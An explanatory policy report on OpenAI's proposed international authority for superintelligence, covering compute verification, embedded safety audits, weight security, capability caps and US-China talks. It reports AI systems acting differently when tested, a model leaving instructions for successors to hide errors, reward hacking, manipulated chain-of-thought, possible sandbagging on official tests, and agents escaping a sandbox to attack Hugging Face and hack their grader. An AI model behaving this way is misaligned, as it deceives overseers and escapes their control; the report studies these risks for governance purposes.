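Distributed training, in which separate data centres work on the same model, weakens any inspection system that relies on finding large buildings. The larger run in the table could in theory use 32 sites of 5,000 chips, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. Connecting the sites efficiently is difficult, but the methods are improving. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. A registry would still list the 160,000 chips, wherever they were, unless the owner had acquired them secretly.

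Much of the danger may also come from running models after training. As companies do more of this, the authority will have more legitimate activity to check. Limits on connections between chips will not help, because they are designed to allow models to run. Baker and colleagues' methods mostly cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but the researchers concede that a powerful model might do harm while running on a smaller scale. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping such models inside closely monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop anyone copying them out.

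Inspection is hardest when a state deliberately hides a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. On the assumptions above, 10,000 chips could complete the 10²⁶ run in about nine and a half months, and 100,000 could complete the larger run in less than five months.

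A registry that started today would have to find millions of chips already in use, some of which were smuggled. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. If the authority tracked every new chip, the number of untracked chips in use would fall as old ones failed or became outdated. But that would require China's participation as well as Nvidia's, since Horinger runs on more than 100,000 chips designed by Huawei.

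### How long the missing tools would take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they studied needed years of research and development, but physical inspection did not. They also thought engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop counters and controls inside the chips. It would then take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If it had started when OpenAI published its post, it would finish between late 2028 and mid-2031. OpenAI's ten-year forecast runs until 2033.

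Baker and colleagues gave no completion date, but wrote in July 2025 that states would probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Money for that research was scarce. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for work on guarantee processors, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

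OpenAI's phrase "some hope" was therefore fair in 2023 and still is. An authority set up now could register new chips, watch large data centres from space, send inspectors to count hardware and protect employees who reported violations. It could also check parts of a declared training run if the developer cooperated. It could not yet prove to a suspicious government that a rival's largest data centre had done only what its owner declared.

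## Audits, limits on release and limits on pace

An inspector can't tell whether a model is safe just by knowing exactly what the company's chips have computed, so OpenAI's proposed authority would use audits, in which independent experts check a model and its developer's practices against a stated standard. The authority could then restrict the model's release, demand better protection against theft, or help limit how fast the whole field advances.

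### One audit from start to finish

The closest thing to such an audit in late 2026 was a pilot scheme at OpenAI. The company announced it on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming four outside groups that would work on its premises. One was Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would spend four months looking for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

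The standard consists of four claims by OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026): training did not give models an incentive for subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Evidence could refute any of these claims, but their wording sets no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, so an auditor and the company could disagree about whether one ambiguous episode refutes the third.

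Apollo has access to the relevant code and datasets, and to records of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the records include the rewards and any available written reasoning. Apollo can also send questions to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training.

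Apollo could use this material to test successive checkpoints in the same tempting situation, see whether bad behaviour becomes more common, and look for the cause in the reward records. If a model had repeatedly earned high scores for hiding its mistakes, the first claim would be false even if the finished model behaved well in every test.

Apollo will publish its findings in two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell the auditors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

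The main consequence of a bad finding in the pilot would be publicity, because OpenAI still decides whether to continue training or release the model. The proposed authority could make that decision itself, and would presumably also choose the auditor and the questions.

### How much an auditor has to see

Outside testers used to get much less access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With "black-box" access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. "White-box" access adds the model's weights, which are most of its trained parameters, and the calculations it performs with them. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

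White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which wording might persuade it to explain how to make a nerve agent. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how small changes to the prompt affect the chance of a harmful answer and keep making changes that increase it. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to test whether it can provide the information it refuses to give. Anyone who stole the weights could do both, so an audit without these methods may underestimate the danger.

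Apollo has good outside-the-box access at OpenAI but mainly black-box access to the models. Goodfire, another of the four assessors, will study the models' internal workings, but its findings are mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

To keep auditors from leaking the weights, Casper and colleagues suggested having them work on the developer's premises or through an interface that lets them run calculations on the weights without downloading them. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include a secure on-site environment.

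### What a passed test proves

Suppose an auditor puts a model in 1,000 tempting situations and it misbehaves in none of them. The highest failure rate *p* that would still produce such a clean result 5 per cent of the time is given by:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This makes *p* about 0.3 per cent. A model that meets a million similar situations a day could still misbehave about 3,000 times a day. To lower that figure to once a day, the auditor would need about three million clean runs.

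The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes what Anthropic (OpenAI's main rival) and two outside evaluators found when they examined Anthropic's new model in 2025. The model often recognised tests of its alignment and then behaved unusually well. It showed this openly about 13 per cent of the time, by accusing the testers of testing it or refusing to answer.

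Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent the idea of a test. The model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier models, so its good results did not come only from recognizing tests, but those results had overstated how well aligned it was.

UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. In joint research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models increasingly favoured satisfying the grader over doing what users had asked as reinforcement learning continued. If the grader rewards the appearance of safety, more training of this kind could make a model better at passing audits without making it safer.

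Auditors have often caught such behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company could rely on this method less and less. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

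An audit is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. The best evidence may come from records of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will search the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce, the fourth assessor, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's evaluations detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

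### The embedded evaluators

The idea of stationing evaluators inside the companies gained support in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed his company to giving an outside team ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

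CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had Anthropic's hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. In November, Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work. OpenAI had signed its agreements by then, but Apollo did not say when its pilot would start.

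| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the team can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can see | Material relevant to the four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information whose release is technically infeasible, threatens security or exposes intellectual property |
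| Contact with employees | Staff can talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, outside the withheld categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

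OpenAI's version gives assessors much less access than an employee would have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This is a serious limitation because an auditor who sees only what the company selects may not know which questions to ask. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

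Anthropic's terms are better, but so far only METR has them. CNA describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval before they can publish. That tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

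Anthropic has set four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The evaluators must have enough expertise to notice when a test fails, be economically and operationally independent of the company, see how it trained the models, and be free to publish. These would also be sensible rules for an international authority's auditors. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangements, which makes full independence hard to achieve.

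### Release, and what happens before it

OpenAI's 2023 proposal would let the authority restrict "degrees of deployment". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a similar restriction by the US government. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

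The episode showed that a government can take a model off the world market almost at once, but the government involved had no standard process for deciding when this was justified. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards a day earlier. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that officials without a safety standard will refuse every request for a general release, because no developer can know what evidence would satisfy them. An international authority without a standard would have the same problem.

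In an earlier essay, *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball also doubted that a single licensing body could deal with every risk from such a general technology. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids this objection by limiting the authority to existential risk. Amodei has proposed a similarly limited system for the United States. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted outside experts to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

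Limits on release do not prevent harm during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The attackers were a large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. They had escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. According to Amodei, they cooperated closely, attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them.

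The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was as badly aligned could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is a guess, and Amodei heads a competing company, but he acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

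The agents escaped during a test, so a rule requiring more testing before release might even have increased the risk. Moving the tests to a public body would not necessarily help either. According to LawAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests frontier models, was among those that announced serious containment failures that summer.

OpenAI has since extended its precautions to development. Altman wrote in September that company safety policies had focused mainly on releasing finished models and did not cover what happened before release (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Some countries have long required operators of nuclear plants and railways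 to write them.

The main claim in a safety case for a training run might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company during training. That could depend on further claims, for example that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could shut it down in time. Engineers would support each claim with evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to break out of the sandbox. The July incident would have refuted the claim that the model cannot reach the internet.

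A safety case requires the developer to explain why the work is safe, and a reviewer can reject it if part of the argument is missing, whereas a model can pass an ordinary audit because nobody found a fault. Before a training run, the argument has to rely on earlier models and on the containment around the new one. Part of it may also depend on reading the model's chain of thought, which Pachocki expects to become less reliable.

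OpenAI writes these cases itself, although it says its embedded assessors' work complements them. An international authority could require its own approval before a large training run began, which would add a control over training that is missing from the 2023 post's list of powers.

### Protection against theft

Control over release also fails if somebody steals the model. OpenAI wanted the authority to set "levels of security" but did not define any. A year later, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defined five levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

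| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or a disloyal employee | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred experts for a year, with up to $10 million |
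| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts for several years, with up to $1 billion |

RAND advised developers to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. Slow connections also give the company time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days.

The authority could match the required security level to the danger. A model that would mainly interest criminals might need level 3, but a superintelligence would need level 5, because rival states would want it more than almost anything else. RAND thought level 5 would take years to reach and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that accepted such help would depend on its own government, which might make it harder for the authority to send in foreign inspectors.

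RAND's scale also rates attackers by the people, time and money they have. If AI agents can do much of the work, a criminal group may be able to mount an attack that RAND would have expected only from a state. The scale is mainly about people breaking in to steal a model, whereas in July the agents started inside OpenAI's systems and broke out.

### A yearly limit on capability

The most demanding idea in OpenAI's post is a limit on how much capability at the frontier may grow each year. OpenAI did not specify a rate or a unit for measuring it. The best existing unit is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

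A single benchmark would not work for long, because a test that is hard for one generation of models is often trivial for the next. Epoch therefore estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, using the relation:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test. It set the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025).

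The best score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, so a cap of 7 points a year would roughly halve the rate of progress. The 20-point step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took 14 months, but under the cap it would have taken almost three years.

Halving the pace of progress doubles the time left before models reach a dangerous level of capability. If that level is two years away at the present rate, the cap adds two years, but if it is six months away, the cap adds only six months. Amodei believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. A cap of 7 points a year would add that much time only if those levels were still about 14 to 28 points away when it took effect.

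The index would be an awkward basis for a legal limit, because it measures general ability rather than danger. A model could gain 5 points overall while its hacking ability improved enormously. Running ten times as many agents at once would leave the score unchanged, although the July incident suggests that large groups of agents can be dangerous in their own right. The score is also an estimate, and an uncertainty of 2 points in either direction would be more than a quarter of the yearly allowance. When models get nearly everything right on the existing benchmarks, Epoch has to add harder ones, which can change earlier scores.

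Epoch can calculate scores only for models with available test results, so an authority would have to test unreleased models itself, with questions that developers had not seen. Companies now want high scores, but under a cap they would sometimes want low ones. A developer could then train its model to give wrong answers on anything that looked like an official test.

Nobody knows a model's exact score until it exists, so an authority would often discover a violation after the fact. If a new model scored 4 points above the limit, its developer might have to keep it out of use for about seven months, until the limit rose to that score. Testing checkpoints during training would allow an earlier stop, but only if the authority had the kind of access that Apollo is getting at OpenAI.

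The effect on companies that lag behind depends on how the rule works. OpenAI's wording suggests a ceiling on the frontier, with companies below it free to advance at any speed until they reach it. The rule could instead limit each company's own growth. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 160, a follower's scores 150, and each would gain 14 points a year without a limit.

| Rule | Leader and follower after one year | Leader and follower after two years |
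|---|---|---|
| No cap | 174 and 164 | 188 and 178 |
| The ceiling rises by 7 points a year | 167 and 164 | 174 and 174 |
| Each company may gain 7 points a year | 167 and 157 | 174 and 164 |

With a ceiling, the follower catches up after about 17 months, so the leader has good reason to oppose the rule. With a limit on each company's pace, the leader keeps its 10-point lead for as long as the rule lasts, which would suit OpenAI or Anthropic but not a newcomer. The ceiling is fairer and makes more sense for safety, since a weaker model doesn't become dangerous by improving quickly to a level that others have already reached. But it would also bring more companies to the most dangerous level, and the authority would have to supervise all of them.

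### The calls for pacing in 2026

OpenAI's proposed growth limit received little attention in 2023, but slowing AI development became a mainstream subject in 2026. In June of that year, OpenAI asked for a body able to slow development. A month later, the developers asked the US government for work on pacing tools.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing model improvement. One was the attack on Hugging Face, and the other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand and control. As the next step after embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Governments would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

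He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. By 2026 researchers could use the extra time to study those problems in real systems. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down later rather than earlier, although by then there may be much less time left.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI, but said this did not mean stopping. Constantin reports that Amodei had asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. Altman supported a federal framework but did not think companies needed to wait for one, or for an exemption, before starting work on safety.

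Neither man proposed a fixed number of points a year. Pachocki wrote that confidence in safety must limit how fast companies scale up their systems, and that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Under such a rule, how fast a developer could advance would depend on how good its safety evidence was. That is more sensible than a uniform cap because it responds to the danger. But somebody would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, which brings back all the difficulties of auditing.

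*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, shows how such a rule could work between companies. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and the other participants would pause too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor would test every participant's models. In another, the law would require the tests and the pauses. The proposed authority could be that auditor, though companies might then have a reason to avoid any test they expected to fail.

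In November Amodei added "speed limits" on full recursive self-improvement to a list of principles for legislation. Such a limit could restrict how companies do research instead of how capable their models are. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An authority could cap a ratio like this, and could calculate it before anyone trained a new model. However, the authority would have to rely heavily on company records, and a day's work by one agent can be worth far more than a day's work by another.

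Pachocki also said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them. If criminals or hostile states already have powerful hacking models, a developer that slows down may leave hospitals and power grids with weaker protection. Kahn called this circular, because the answer to the dangers of powerful AI becomes more powerful AI. The trade-off is still real when some developers refuse to slow down, but the argument is much weaker if everyone slows down together.

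Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, computer scientists at Anglia Ruskin University, call a slowdown an incomplete objective. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new 'four as' framework to tackle key ethical challenges* explains that capabilities can now improve through better tools, memory and coordination between agents, without a new frontier model. A capability index would show these gains only if testers used the same tools as the developer.

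Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those outsiders can examine. It would reduce misuse but leave the risk of another incident like the one in July.

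Companies also have strong financial reasons to keep developing new models. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of this. Anthropic would therefore owe more than $400 billion whether or not it slowed down. It could still use the computers to serve customers, but a long delay between new models would make it harder to earn the money back.

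## Whether states would agree

OpenAI's proposed authority could inspect, audit and restrict developers only if governments let it. The most important are the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The political case for such a body depends on five premises:

1. The leading states see a danger that they share.
2. They would rather hold back together than race.
3. They would admit foreign inspectors.
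4. Other states would act if inspectors found a breach.
5. Governments could arrange all this before superintelligence arrives.

The authority needs all five to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent.

### What governments did from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states could create one. He then appointed an advisory body of outside experts, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The experts considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. Instead, they proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They said governments might need a stronger institution, with powers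 to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

Governments also met outside the UN. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, as Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported. In Seoul six months later, 27 governments and the EU promised to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. China did not sign that statement, but it signed the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

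In the same month, UN members began consultations on a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where all member states can discuss it. The five Nordic countries expressed support in the *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025), from Sweden's Permanent Mission to the UN. The General Assembly created both bodies that August, but neither can inspect a developer or bind a government.

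The US government has opposed anything stronger. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A year later Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

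China proposed its own world AI cooperation body in July 2025 and launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, it appeals to developing countries by promising to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. This promise is closer to the IAEA's task of spreading nuclear energy than to its inspections.

Governments have come closest to OpenAI's idea in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. The signatories include the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). They asked developers to accept mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge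 the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds.

The powers in OpenAI's post include setting standards and verifying compliance. But the signatories asked only that UN members consider such a body, and they did not propose letting it block a release. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not join. Support has since grown to more than 30 countries, according to Regroup Playbook, a newsletter that argues for an aviation-style agency.

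Several governments preferred their own plans. Regroup Playbook lists a framework convention from Singapore, a UN convention from Türkiye and a set of global principles from the United Kingdom. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker an agreement when his country chairs the G20. Singapore's plan is the most developed. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, would begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, and he cited the IAEA as the model for verification. Biometric Update reports that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. The Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December.

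### The US-China dialogue

While Trump was rejecting global rules, his government opened talks with China. The two countries had held one official meeting on AI, in May 2024 under President Joe Biden, and none for the next two years (Xiao, 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, neither of whom runs a body that regulates AI, led the first round in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that the round was part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

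Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for these notifications and another round of talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their announcements side by side. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI, so the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about the superintelligence in OpenAI's post.

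The channel is still mostly a plan. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an incident and who would answer on each side. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, says that people close to the Chinese negotiators wanted the November round to settle such points, including what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to report them.

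Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

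The formal dialogue due in November was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as the 27th. Three days before that date, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. Whether the two sides met on the 27th remains unconfirmed.

### Whether the danger is shared

Xiao Qian, who studies international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the best case that agreement is possible. She argues that the United States and China now agree at least on the importance of AI safety, and notes that the heads of leading developers in both countries have begun to speak publicly about preparing for AGI. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump has said the technology "may be too super". The escape of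 OpenAI's agents in July also gave governments a real incident to discuss, and the UN's scientific panel called it one of the clearest warnings so far of how humans could lose control.

However, governments can agree that AI is dangerous while having different dangers in mind. When Bessent announced the dialogue in May, he said it was meant to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) also describes a shared worry about terrorists and criminals. A government with that worry wants strong security around its developers' models. It has no obvious reason to slow those developers down, and it might see foreign inspectors as another way for the models to leak.

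OpenAI's proposed authority depends on a different fear, that a developer will build something it cannot control. Trump said in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Xi's language is closer to OpenAI's, but Roytburg points out that it also lets China look responsible while it asks for looser controls on chips. The two governments share enough concern to exchange warnings, but neither has said publicly that superintelligence could end humanity, the danger the authority is meant to prevent.

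### Restraint or a race

A government that accepts the danger may still prefer to race. Suppose it values winning at 100, losing at 20, mutual restraint at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. If it races alone, it wins unless its own system escapes control, which has probability *p*:

value of racing alone = 100 × (1 − p)

The value of racing alone is less than 60 only if the risk, *p*, is above 40 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent would value racing alone at 90, so it would break any agreement it could break unnoticed.

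If the rival races too, fear of catastrophe does much less to deter a government from racing. Holding back is then worth 20 × (1 − *p*). If a second racer adds no further risk, joining the race at even odds of winning is worth 60 × (1 − *p*), since 60 is the average of 100 and 20. That is three times the value of holding back, whatever the value of *p*. Even if a second racer added risk, the government would hold back only if joining cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe to less than a third of what it would otherwise be. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could end up racing because neither trusts the other.

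American officials describe the situation much as this model does. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said that "we must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent argues that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, so the best defence is for American developers to remain at the frontier. On this view, slowing American development would leave the country exposed even if no one ever built a superintelligence. The argument is strongest against restraint by the United States alone, since a mutual agreement would slow Chinese developers too.

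The opposing argument is that winning the race would not benefit the winner. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours strict regulation, thinks that without a slowdown around human-level AI, companies will more likely than not build a superintelligence that is misaligned and able to hide it. In the model, this means *p* is above 50 per cent and mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides. The disagreement is therefore largely over a probability that no one can measure, and the people with the most authority over the decision seem to think it is low.

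A lead in AI can make a government more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American position gives him more leeway to approve discussions. But Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". China would be reluctant to accept a freeze that left it permanently behind. Trump has said he wants "reasonable" rules, but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". That condition probably rules out a limit on yearly growth like the one OpenAI suggested.

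### Foreign inspectors

Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because nobody can say how verification would work. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he calls it practically impossible, citing the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. His claim is too strong for large data centres, since inspectors could find them and count their chips. It is more persuasive for military projects and models already in wide use.

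Amodei proposed a more gradual plan to the Security Council in September. Countries would begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. This order would let states practise inspection where they had little to hide. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI did not include even a first step of this kind. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which operations count as major.

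A more immediate obstacle is that neither government yet inspects its own developers properly. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, point out that no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The US government might therefore have nothing to send through its new channel to China. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released only one.

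The White House Accord on Super Intelligence did not fill this gap. Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies promised internal controls and an outside auditor. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord does not require companies to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines for reporting. A company could find and fix a serious fault, as promised, without telling the government.

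Lee and Hedlin write that China's government, by contrast, has ample power over technology companies but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Officials have visited Chinese developers to discuss limiting the release of their most advanced models, but China has no central body for AI safety.

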